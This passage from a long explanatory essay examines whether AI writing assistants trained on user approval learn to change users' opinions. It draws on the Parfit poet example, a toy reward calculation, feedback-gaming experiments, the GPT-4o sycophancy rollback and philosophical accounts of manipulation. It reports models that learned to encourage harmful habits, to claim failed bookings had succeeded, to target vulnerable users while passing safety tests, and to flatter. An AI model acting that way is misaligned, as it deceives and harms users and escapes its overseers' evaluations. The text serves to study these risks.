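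Scoring an assistant by the user's initial preferences can even reward it for changing the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant scored by that ambition encourages him to become a poet and to remain one. He comes to hate it, but the assistant still scores well because he is doing what he originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues also find problems with five other objectives, which a later section discusses.

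### Short and long horizons

The horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up the reward. Converting Bob doesn't increase that total within two steps, so a short horizon might prevent this kind of influence. A longer one gives the system time for slower kinds of influence and more time to make up for any reward lost along the way. Carroll and colleagues consider a user with two possible cognitive states, where actions have predictable effects and the change is permanent. They prove that if the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it could without it, with reward measured by the user's current preferences, then influence is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon. This is because any one-off loss of reward becomes negligible when averaged over enough steps.

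But a short horizon can reward influence that does harm later. A misleading headline wins a click but loses the site some trust. A system that optimizes only for the next click doesn't account for that loss, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A writing assistant could similarly suggest a sentence that overstates the writer's case, which she might like now and regret when a reader objects. A longer horizon could discourage such suggestions, but it could also reward slower forms of influence.

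The horizon can also be hard to identify. Suppose an assistant chooses one suggestion at a time, but ranks the candidates by how many suggestions it predicts the writer will accept during the rest of the session. Its developers regularly retrain the predictor on data from the latest version. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this process leads to the same behaviour as training on the whole session if the predictions are accurate enough. The predictions may not be that accurate in practice, but an assistant that seems to look one step ahead could still have the incentives of one that looks much further.

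### A toy case for writing

An invented example shows the conditions under which training would reward a writing assistant for changing a writer's view. Training gives the assistant one point for every suggestion the writer accepts. She accepts 60 percent of suggestions that fit her current view, and these have no effect on it. If the assistant promotes another view, she accepts on average only 30 percent of the first three suggestions, then adopts that view and accepts 90 percent of those that follow.

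After n suggestions, fitting her view has earned an average of 0.6n points. If n is at least three, pushing has earned 3 × 0.3 + 0.9(n − 3), or 0.9n − 1.8.

| Suggestions so far | Points from fitting her view | Points from pushing another view |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 16.2 |

The strategies are level after six suggestions, and from the seventh onwards influencing the writer gets more suggestions accepted in total. This result depends on the assumption that she accepts more suggestions after changing her mind (90 percent) than when the assistant simply agrees with her (60 percent). If she accepted 65 percent after changing her mind, the strategies would be level only after 21 suggestions. At 60 percent or less, influence would never catch up.

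This assumption may not hold. A model that writes equally well for every side gets no more reward by moving people from one side to another. It would get more if it wrote better for one side, perhaps because its training text contained more good arguments for that side, or if one view made people's next sentences easier to predict. Jakesch and colleagues' participants accepted more suggestions when they agreed with the assistant, which supports the gap between 30 and 60 percent. But this finding provides little evidence about whether a converted writer would be easier to please than one whose assistant had agreed with her all along.

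The example also assumes that every writer changes their mind after three suggestions. The ten-point shift in the social media experiment suggests that most would not. Suppose that one writer in ten does, and that the assistant can tell who they are and goes back to fitting the views of the other nine. The first three suggestions still lose 0.9 points, but the average gain afterwards is only 0.03 points per suggestion. The assistant would need another 30 suggestions to make up the loss, or 33 in all. Someone who writes with an assistant every day might see that many in a week, but her new opinion would have to last that long.

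### Reasons for doubt

Developers often train assistants on exchanges too short to reward influencing a user now to gain approval later. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes single-turn training as widely adopted. The assistant sees the conversation so far, writes the next response, and gets a score for that response alone. This training can reward flattering or persuading the rater, but it doesn't reward preparing the user to approve of something ten turns later.

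This is beginning to change. In the same study, training assistants on whole conversations with simulated users consistently matched or beat single-turn training only when the simulator was sufficiently human-like. *MIMESIS* (2026) also trains an assistant through complete conversations with a model that has learned to act as the user. Whether such training could teach an assistant to influence users depends on the simulator and the reward. If the simulated user never changes her mind, the assistant gains nothing by trying to change it. A more realistic simulator might improve the assistant and, for the same reason, let it learn that some users can be persuaded. *MIMESIS* rewards success at a task, so changing the user's mind would help only if it made the task easier or affected how the simulator judged the result.

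Influence may also be too hard to learn, even where it would raise the total reward. In the toy case, each of the first three pushes lowers the immediate reward. If an assistant pushed another view at random one time in ten, it would make three pushes in a row from a given starting point only once in a thousand attempts. If those pushes persuaded one writer in ten, it would succeed once in ten thousand attempts. Training would then have to detect a small later gain among the other reasons people accept or reject suggestions. A model that already favored one view would make several pushes in a row much more often, so an accidental bias might make the strategy easier to find. The model's ability also matters. In the simulated news recommender, Krueger and colleagues saw the extra shift in users only among systems that predicted clicks with more than 60 percent accuracy.

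*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested what a standard reward model favours, using 360 artificial prompts that invited an assistant to weaken the user's own judgement, for example by making a value judgement for her. The researchers generated several responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more responses imitates stronger training. The reward model sometimes preferred a response that could disempower the user when a better one was available, but it showed no strong preference for such responses, although raw user feedback would suggest one. This is somewhat reassuring about single responses, but the experiment didn't test whether training on whole conversations would reward an assistant for gradually changing someone's mind.

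A biased assistant can change people's opinions without any influence incentive. Nothing suggests that the directional bias Tsirtsis and colleagues found came from a reward for changing anyone's opinion. A writer adopting her assistant's view is not, by itself, evidence that the training objective rewarded the change. The distinction is narrower under the definition used by Carroll and colleagues, which includes side effects. Suppose raters like cheerful drafts, and writing cheerful drafts makes people more favourable towards their subject. Every policy that maximised reward would then change the writer, so there would be an influence incentive even though the reward did not depend on her new opinion. A bias left over from the training text would not create such an incentive if the reward function scored an unbiased draft just as highly.

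### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to stop training from rewarding influence over things like a person's political beliefs. They call such a thing delicate if it is hard to write a reward function for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Their approach builds on the idea of an instrumental control incentive. As *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains, a system has this incentive over something if being able to choose how its action affects that thing, separately from the action's other effects, would matter. This requires a causal path from the action, through that thing, to the reward.

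A path-specific objective leaves this path out when it calculates the score. Each action gets the reward it would have earned if the delicate thing had developed as it would have under some default action. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can reach an ice cream by a long route worth 1 point or a short one worth 10, but a person is blocking the short one. Ordinary training teaches the robot to push the person into a river and take the short route. The path-specific objective scores the short route as if the person were still standing there, so pushing earns nothing and the robot takes the long route.

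In the toy writing case, the objective would score every suggestion as if the writer still held her original view. Pushing another view would then always earn 0.3 points per suggestion, or 6 points after 20 suggestions, compared with 12 for fitting her view. But nobody can observe what she would have accepted if she had not changed her mind. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone cannot identify such effects over more than one step, so developers need extra assumptions or a simulation. A simulated user like the one in *MIMESIS* might help, if developers could hold the user's opinion fixed while everything else about the user responded normally. The choice of default opinion also matters, because always using the writer's original one would bring back some of the problems of initial preferences.

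A system can still influence its users after the incentive to do so is removed. When Farquhar and colleagues tried their method in a version of Krueger's simulated news recommender, users' preferences changed more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still changed because simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations had some effect. The method therefore makes a system safe only if accidental influence does little harm, a condition the researchers call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. The Cornell experiments cast some doubt on this, because writers' attitudes shifted even though the assistants had not been trained to exploit changes in their opinions. An accidental slant of the same strength would presumably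 have the same effect.

A penalty on the change itself would also cover accidental influence. In a 2022 study of recommenders, Carroll and colleagues rewarded a system both for engagement and for choosing content that users would have liked with their initial tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, while the score based on initial tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21. For a writing assistant, developers could replace the random recommendations with an estimate of what the writer would have believed after writing alone. The assistant would lose points for drawing her into a conspiracy theory, but it could also lose points for showing her a good argument that she would not have found on her own.

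## Do trained assistants influence their users in this way?

They do in simulations, where language models trained on simulated users' approval learned to deceive some of those users and encourage harmful plans. Companies have also released assistants that side with users far more often than other people do, and OpenAI attributes this behavior in one of its releases partly to training on users' ratings. But nobody has yet shown that an assistant in public use learned to change its users' opinions because doing so earned reward.

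### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another model scored its replies as those users might. They then trained the model to write more like it had in the highest-scoring conversations and less like in the lowest-scoring ones, and repeated the process with the updated model.

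They did this in four settings. Users of a therapy chatbot wanted to do something harmful, such as drink or steal, and gave high scores to replies that encouraged them. Users who asked political questions revealed their own opinions and liked replies that agreed with them. People booking a trip or a restaurant table could not see that the booking tool had failed, and tended to give low scores if the model mentioned an error. Some users asked whether to try something risky, such as online gambling. If they went ahead, they enjoyed it and scored the rest of the conversation more highly.

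Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and told people that failed bookings had succeeded. It also left out the risks of gambling and similar activities, so that more users tried them. Larger Google models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

The advice on risky activities is closest to the influence incentives described earlier, because the model gained by changing what people decided to do. In the therapy and political settings, it gained by going along with what people already wanted. Williams and colleagues call all of these behaviors "feedback gaming" and distinguish them from deeper, more lasting changes to a person's preferences. The conversations in their experiments were short, with only one or two replies from the model. When they tried up to ten replies, training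 became unstable and the model did not become much more harmful. Their results therefore don't show whether training would produce a slow strategy like the one that converts Bob to conspiracy theories.

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to drink, so the researchers used background notes to describe only some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and had the rest reward sound advice. Even when these vulnerable users made up only 2 percent of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly. It could also do this when the notes did not mention gullibility. The invented writing assistant in the previous section needed a similar ability.

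### Attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could make a developer think the problem was solved.

The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped inventing successful bookings and instead tried to talk people out of their plans, for instance by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones.

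Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice) often did not detect the change. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. A general test is unlikely to contain the personal details that trigger the behaviour.

The main limitation is that researchers wrote the instructions that determined what simulated users would reward. The experiments show that a model can learn to find and exploit users who reward harmful replies, but not how common such users are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting with risky activities is unrealistic. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators into giving incorrect feedback on factual and programming questions.

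Later work extended the simulations to persuasive writing. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election simulation, vote share rose by 4.9 percent and disinformation by 22.3 percent. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent and disinformation by 188.6 percent. Disinformation increased even though the models had been told to remain truthful. The training rewarded influence on readers, while the earlier theory concerned influence on the user. But someone who used such a model to write a campaign post would publish false claims under her own name, and the research on self-persuasion suggests that she might start to believe them.

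### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

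The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

This is the best public evidence that rewarding approval can affect a widely used assistant, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. The assistant's hidden instructions may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them before and after the rollback, and found differences that could explain some of the flattery.

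OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check because they included the same kind of rating that the update had started to reward. OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

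The company did not report whether the update changed anyone's opinions. An assistant that agrees with everyone might seem unlikely to do so.

### How agreement can harden a view

A one-sided assistant pulls a writer who disagrees with it towards its own fixed position. A sycophantic assistant moves towards the writer's position instead, but it can leave her surer of that position than the evidence justifies. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly, if she thinks the assistant is giving her a fair sample of the evidence.

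Suppose a writer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that standardized testing helps schools, which gives odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. She asks an assistant for reports from individual schools. If testing helps, 80 percent of schools would report good results. If it doesn't, 40 percent would. Each good report doubles the odds that testing helps (0.8 / 0.4), and each bad one cuts them to a third (0.2 / 0.6).

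Suppose that testing does not help. In a fair sample of five reports, two would typically be good, so her odds would fall to 1.5 × 2² × (1/3)³ = 0.22, a probability of 18 percent. A sycophantic assistant selects reports as if her view were true, so four of the five are good and her odds rise to 1.5 × 2⁴ × (1/3) = 8, or 89 percent. Someone who told the same assistant that testing was useless would get mostly bad reports and become more confident in that view. Batista and Griffiths prove that if people state each view in proportion to how likely they think it is, the average belief does not change. An experiment that measured only average belief could therefore miss the effect completely.

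The researchers tested the idea with 557 people, who had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. A person might guess that the numbers go up by two, and a chatbot that then offers 8, 10, 12 makes this guess look better without testing it. Only 5.9 percent of people found the rule when GPT-5.1 had no special instructions about which numbers to offer, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random sets of even numbers. The chatbot without special instructions also raised people's confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. When the chatbot tried to disprove people's guesses, still only 14.1 percent found the rule.

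Assistants also tend to side with users about their personal conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against all of these posters, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases.

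In one of the study's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" than those with the critical one, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. In letters to the other person, half of those who had used the sycophantic chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had used the critical one.

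The study had no neutral group, so the critical chatbot may have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

In another of the experiments, people trusted a reply that agreed with them less if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment in which a computer praised people for how they played a guessing game. The praise made them feel better about themselves and rate their performance higher, even when the researchers had told them it had nothing to do with how they had played.

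For political opinions, the choice of facts seems to matter more than flattery. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. One-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. People also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased. In an experiment on ranked-choice voting, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) varied the slant of the information and the level of flattery separately. Slant had a strong effect on attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect.

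If people give high ratings because they enjoy validation, and the model usually supplies validation together with one-sided facts, training on those ratings will reinforce both. The model could then learn to harden people's opinions even if doing so never increased its reward.

However, sycophantic advice doesn't always harden opinions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered them and mostly offered considerations that favoured their initial leanings, yet on average the advice moved them away from those leanings. Most of the experts they surveyed had predicted otherwise. Perhaps people already knew the case for their own side, so they learned more about the other side even from lopsided advice.

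If assistants do influence their users in this way, the danger is greatest when they leave out the other side entirely. Such omissions are common in persuasive writing, because someone who wants help defending a view usually asks only for reasons to hold it. They may also become more common the longer someone uses an assistant. Researchers at Penn State and MIT found that long conversations and stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with that user or mirror their views.

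### Messages that people regretted sending

*Who's in Charge?*, whose reward model test the previous section described, also looked for harm in real use. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions had a model classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for "action distortion", in which a person hands an AI something that should express her own values, such as a message to her partner, and ends up doing something that doesn't fit those values. In their example, someone who cares about a forest is short of time and has an AI draft a public comment, which misstates her position.

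Serious risks of this kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The most common form was complete scripting, where Claude supplied the exact words and the person apparently used them unchanged. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached them on, mostly to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. Many regretted it immediately, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018 percent) contained signs that someone had actually acted against their own values.

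Regret is an imperfect measure. Some of the messages led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and a person might disown a message because it failed, even if it accurately expressed her feelings at the time. But the researchers could count only people who expressed their regret in the same conversation. People who write about politics have less reason to do that, since a letter to a newspaper may get no reply, while an angry former partner may reply within minutes. The study also describes about 50 cases in which people had Claude write entire news articles, mostly on military and political topics, and accepted them without changes. Nobody knows whether those articles reflected what the people thought.

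Regret also can't reveal when an assistant has changed both the text and the writer's attitude. Jakesch and colleagues found a shift in participants' posts, which the study classifies as action distortion. But a participant whose attitude had shifted to match her post would have had no reason to regret it.

Users' ratings have the same weakness. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs that people had acted against their own values received a thumbs-up far less often, probably because many of those people had expressed regret. Training on such ratings would discourage messages that people regret soon enough to complain about, but could encourage false beliefs that they are happy with.

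### Three causes of influence

A suggestion alone rarely shows why an assistant made it. The mother's assistant might praise standardized tests because such praise was common in its training texts. A testing company might have paid for a hidden instruction to praise them. Or the assistant might have learned during training that writers who came to support testing accepted more of its suggestions.

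These causes would produce different patterns of influence. A leaning learned from training texts should be present before any training on feedback and should affect most users in a similar way. The effect of an operator's instruction should largely disappear when the operator removes the instruction. A strategy that the model learned because it was rewarded should grow stronger as that training continues, and might appear only with people on whom it works, as in the simulated therapy conversations.

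The causes can be hard to separate in practice. Training on feedback can strengthen a leaning the model already had, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers don't know how much sycophancy comes from each source. A model can also learn a habit for reward, such as cheerful writing, that influences people only as a side effect.

| Cause | Effect on the text in co-writing | Effect on the writer's attitude in co-writing |
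|---|---|---|
| Leaning inherited from training texts | Probably shown: models from several companies edit posts in similar directions without instructions to take a side | Not tested |
| Operator's instruction | Shown for social media, school testing and other issues | Shown in the Cornell experiments, at least for a few minutes |
| Strategy learned because changing the writer earned reward | Not shown | Not shown |

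The first row is marked "probably" because the models in those comparisons had also been trained on feedback, which may have caused some of the bias. The last row is empty because nobody appears to have trained a writing assistant on how often people accept its suggestions and then checked whether it had learned to change their opinions.

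## When does influence on a writer count as manipulation?

An AI writing assistant can make the same suggestions whether its operator secretly instructed it to favor a view or it has a bias that nobody noticed. On most philosophical accounts, the secret instruction is manipulative, but philosophers disagree about the unnoticed bias. Some define manipulation by what the target knows or how well she reasons, while others define it by the aims of whoever influences her.

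Four cases show where the accounts differ. In the first, the mother from the first example writes her post with an assistant that suggests only arguments for standardized testing, because a testing company has paid the firm that runs the assistant to add a hidden instruction. In the second, the assistant makes the same suggestions because of the texts it learned from, and nobody at the firm has noticed. In the third, she writes to the local paper that tests "probably" help more than they hurt. An editor who wants livelier letters changes "probably" to "clearly" and sends her the new version, which she approves. In the fourth, she talks to a tutor at an evening class, who asks how a university should compare grades from two schools and what happens to pupils whose teachers underrate them. She comes away thinking that tests should count for more than grades, which she had never believed.

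### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish two ways to influence a decision: changing a person's options and changing how she understands them. In their example, a car dealership manager wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that summer customers shop later in the day, or she can offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion because she makes her case openly and the staff can refuse. If she threatens their jobs, she coerces them by leaving only one acceptable option. Even then, they know why they are staying late, whereas people who have been manipulated often can't fully explain why they acted as they did.

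If the manager has no power to fire anyone, her threat is also deception, which means causing someone to believe something false. Manipulators often use deception, but they don't have to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and mentions several real, recent crashes. A one-sided assistant can work in the same way, with suggestions that are all true.

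It is harder to say whether nudges are manipulative. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a way of presenting choices that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding anything or changing their incentives much. The usual example is putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. An inline suggestion is similar in that the writer is free to ignore it. Some defenders of nudges argue that they can't be manipulative because something has to be at eye level. The makers of a writing assistant could likewise argue that every suggestion has to mention some argument first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late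 for a job interview. Some slant in a writing assistant may be just as unavoidable, but choosing a particular slant for money would still need a justification.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. It affects someone's beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour without her awareness, or it keeps her from becoming aware of it by undermining assumptions she can normally rely on.

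Susser and colleagues' best argument for this is a pair of stories about a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one, friends parade fine martinis in front of her and she gives in. In the other, different friends who know she worries about her weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She stays sober, which she admits is the better decision. Susser and colleagues think that only the second group manipulated her, and that she would feel this too if she found out. She could weigh the open temptation against her other reasons, but she couldn't weigh a plan she didn't know about.

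Nobody understands everything that affects their decisions, and Susser and colleagues say that the definition doesn't require people to. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet isn't a hidden influence, even if a smoker doesn't know the psychology behind it, because she can guess who put it there and roughly why. It would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the picture, hoping that smokers would take up drinking. People who use a writing assistant probably assume that it is designed to guess or improve what they want to say. A paid instruction to the assistant makes that assumption false without giving them any sign of it.

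The usual counterexample is a guilt trip. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father thinks New York is dangerous and keeps telling his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes there, until she cancels her holiday. She can clearly see what he is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that a person in her position either could not resist, and so was coerced, or could have resisted and was simply moved by bad reasons. This division is a little too simple, because few people would call the father's behaviour coercion, and "moved by bad reasons" fairly describes a good deal of manipulation.

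Klenk also objects that, on this definition, an attempt at manipulation doesn't count as manipulation if the target sees through it. Whether a car salesman manipulates would then depend on how alert his customer is, and governments might conclude that they should educate customers and leave salesmen alone. This objection is partly about words. Susser and colleagues treat "manipulate" like "deceive", as something one can try and fail to do. They have a separate term, "manipulative practices", for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, and the salesman's failed trick would presumably qualify.

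### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulating a person to adjusting their psychological levers, mainly belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the ones relevant to the matter at hand. Their desires should match what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions should suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person away from these ideals.

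Iago manipulates Othello largely without telling outright lies. He insinuates, and he draws attention to irrelevant facts until a misplaced handkerchief looks like proof of adultery. Noggle lists leading questions and loaded words among the means of manipulation. A one-sided assistant could similarly give a writer so many sound arguments for testing that the writer never considers the arguments against it.

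The account is attractive because it explains why the same technique can be manipulative in one setting and decent in another, which no list of forbidden techniques could do. Suppose a friend describes starving children in vivid detail so that you will give their suffering the weight he thinks it deserves. Noggle calls this moral persuasion, even though it works on the emotions. If the friend did it to distract you from something he considered more important, it would be manipulation.

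For Noggle, the ideals that count are those of the person doing the influencing. He draws an analogy with lying, since someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is mistaken but isn't a liar. It follows that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear doesn't manipulate anyone, although Noggle adds that the racist may be doing something worse. The philosopher Gillian Brock offered the counterexample of an advertiser who believes in the product and sells it by non-rational means. Werner (2024) argues that an account centred on the influencer can't disregard whether the influencer's ideals are valid.

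The exception could be large for writing assistants. A firm whose managers are devoted to standardized testing might secretly slant the suggestions it gives a million writers without manipulating any of them. But the managers would have to believe that the counterarguments they left out were false or irrelevant. If they left them out because they might persuade writers, they were trying to keep relevant considerations from those writers, which is manipulation however devoted the managers are to testing.

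Nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative even though they don't give the target any faulty belief or emotion. Noggle later proposed a broader definition in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), where manipulation is the attempt to get someone to make a mistake. Giving in to pressure against one's better judgement counts as a mistake.

### Getting round reason

Many people would define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this definition is either too narrow or too broad. It does explain why manipulation seems to be the opposite of rational persuasion, and it fits the popular idea of a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking, though real subliminal advertising is probably far less powerful. But taken literally, the definition excludes most ordinary manipulation,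 because a person who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it. If it covers every non-rational influence, it includes graphic pictures of the dangers of texting while driving, and even dressing smartly for a job interview.

Some philosophers have therefore turned to defining manipulation as influence that damages reasoning, rather than influence that bypasses it. Jason Hanna describes at least some types of manipulation as the intentional use of non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo thinks that manipulators use our ability to reason to undermine our efforts to respond to the reasons we have.

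Renzo's version fits writing with an assistant much better than the image of the subliminal advertisement does. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed judged each suggestion, often with good grounds for agreeing, but they thought less about whether the sentences together gave a fair picture of the subject. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are several notions of a reason (moral and prudential, objective and subjective), and that the account is hard to evaluate until its defenders say which ones a manipulator interferes with. For example, someone writing a speech for a debating competition has a good reason to ignore the other side.

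### Indifference to reasons

Klenk argues that a person acts manipulatively if she uses some method to get someone to do, think or feel a certain thing, and disregards whether that method reveals to him any reasons he may have for it. Klenk at first called this disregard carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he prefers "indifference", because manipulators often plan with great care. They are indifferent only to whether their target sees why he should do as they want.

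The best argument for this view is that it covers hidden influence as well as open manipulation, and that it doesn't require the manipulator to wish anyone harm or even to want them to believe something false. A fraudster, for example, may not care what his victim believes as long as he gets the money.

A case from the philosopher Moti Gorin tests the view. A politician wins over voters with rational arguments, but only because she thinks they are the most effective way to get elected. Klenk thinks she still acts manipulatively, since she cares only about effectiveness. One could as easily take the case as a counterexample, because she gave the voters good reasons and they responded to them. If anything is wrong, it seems to be her character rather than what she did to the voters.

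On Klenk's account, parents who coax small children without explaining themselves are also manipulators. He accepts this and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. He is more worried about generative AI, and says that it remains a key challenge to avoid classifying these systems as manipulative too broadly. The worry is justified, because if a model has been trained to produce whatever raters prefer, the aim of showing people their reasons may not explain any of its sentences, even the helpful ones.

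### Systems without intentions

On Noggle's 1996 account, manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray. Susser and colleagues also require that somebody intends the influence to be hidden. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) argues that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, but that nobody can identify one in many cases where algorithms select what people see. Graff concludes that "manipulation" is the wrong diagnosis for such cases.

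Klenk defines manipulation in terms of function instead of intention. Some websites make it easy to subscribe and very hard to cancel. The function of that design is to lock customers in, which explains why the page looks as it does, whatever any particular designer intended. On this view, a program could manipulate someone without having a mind if its function is to affect people and it doesn't do so by revealing reasons.

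Carroll and colleagues examine AI systems that manipulate people even though their designers did not intend this. They characterise manipulation along four dimensions, each of which is problematic as part of a definition.

| Dimension | What it asks | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Does influencing the person increase the system's reward in training? | A system may never act on an incentive, and it could behave manipulatively by chance without one |
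| Intent | Can we understand the system as planning how its behaviour will serve an objective? | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change her? | It is unclear whether she must know how the system was trained, how it chooses, or only that it is operating |
| Harm | Does the influence leave her worse off? | People disagree about which changes of belief are harmful |

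Dropping a dimension from the definition creates other problems. If harm were left out, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises would count as manipulative even if students had asked for it, because its whole purpose is to change what they believe. If intent were left out, a system would count as manipulative even if it did something covert and harmful only once, while exploring at random. Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a final definition.

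Their notion of intent doesn't require consciousness, and they describe a test for it, drawing on work by Kenton and others. Researchers would change the situation so that the system's usual behaviour no longer influences the person, and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Suppose the mother has heard a convincing reply to the argument about comparing schools. An assistant that merely leans towards testing would keep producing that argument, while one that was planning to convert her would try something else. By this standard, the assistants in the 2023 Cornell experiment had little intent of their own, since they needed the researchers' second instruction to stay on their side of the argument.

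It is much easier to see how a firm can manipulate writers through its assistant, because the firm has intentions and can use the assistant to act on them. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible even if intent is attributed to their system.

A harder case is a firm that never chose a slant, later learns of it, and keeps quiet because customers seem happy. From then on somebody intends the influence to stay hidden, so the firm's conduct fits Susser and colleagues' definition. It would also be manipulative on the indifference view if the firm keeps the slant in order to influence its customers. An accidental slant can thus become manipulation by the firm without any change to the model. The philosopher Marcia Baron would go further, since she thinks people can manipulate without being aware of intending to, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless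 about how. Her view might cover a firm that set out to maximise accepted suggestions and never checked how else it was affecting its users.

### Applying the accounts to the four cases

The table gives the most natural verdict on each case. For reasoning, it uses the versions by Hanna and Renzo, which require an intention.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | Damaged reasoning | Indifference to reasons |
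|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete secretly set to favour testing | Manipulative | Manipulative, unless the firm thinks the missing arguments are false or irrelevant | Manipulative, if it makes her deliberation worse | Manipulative |
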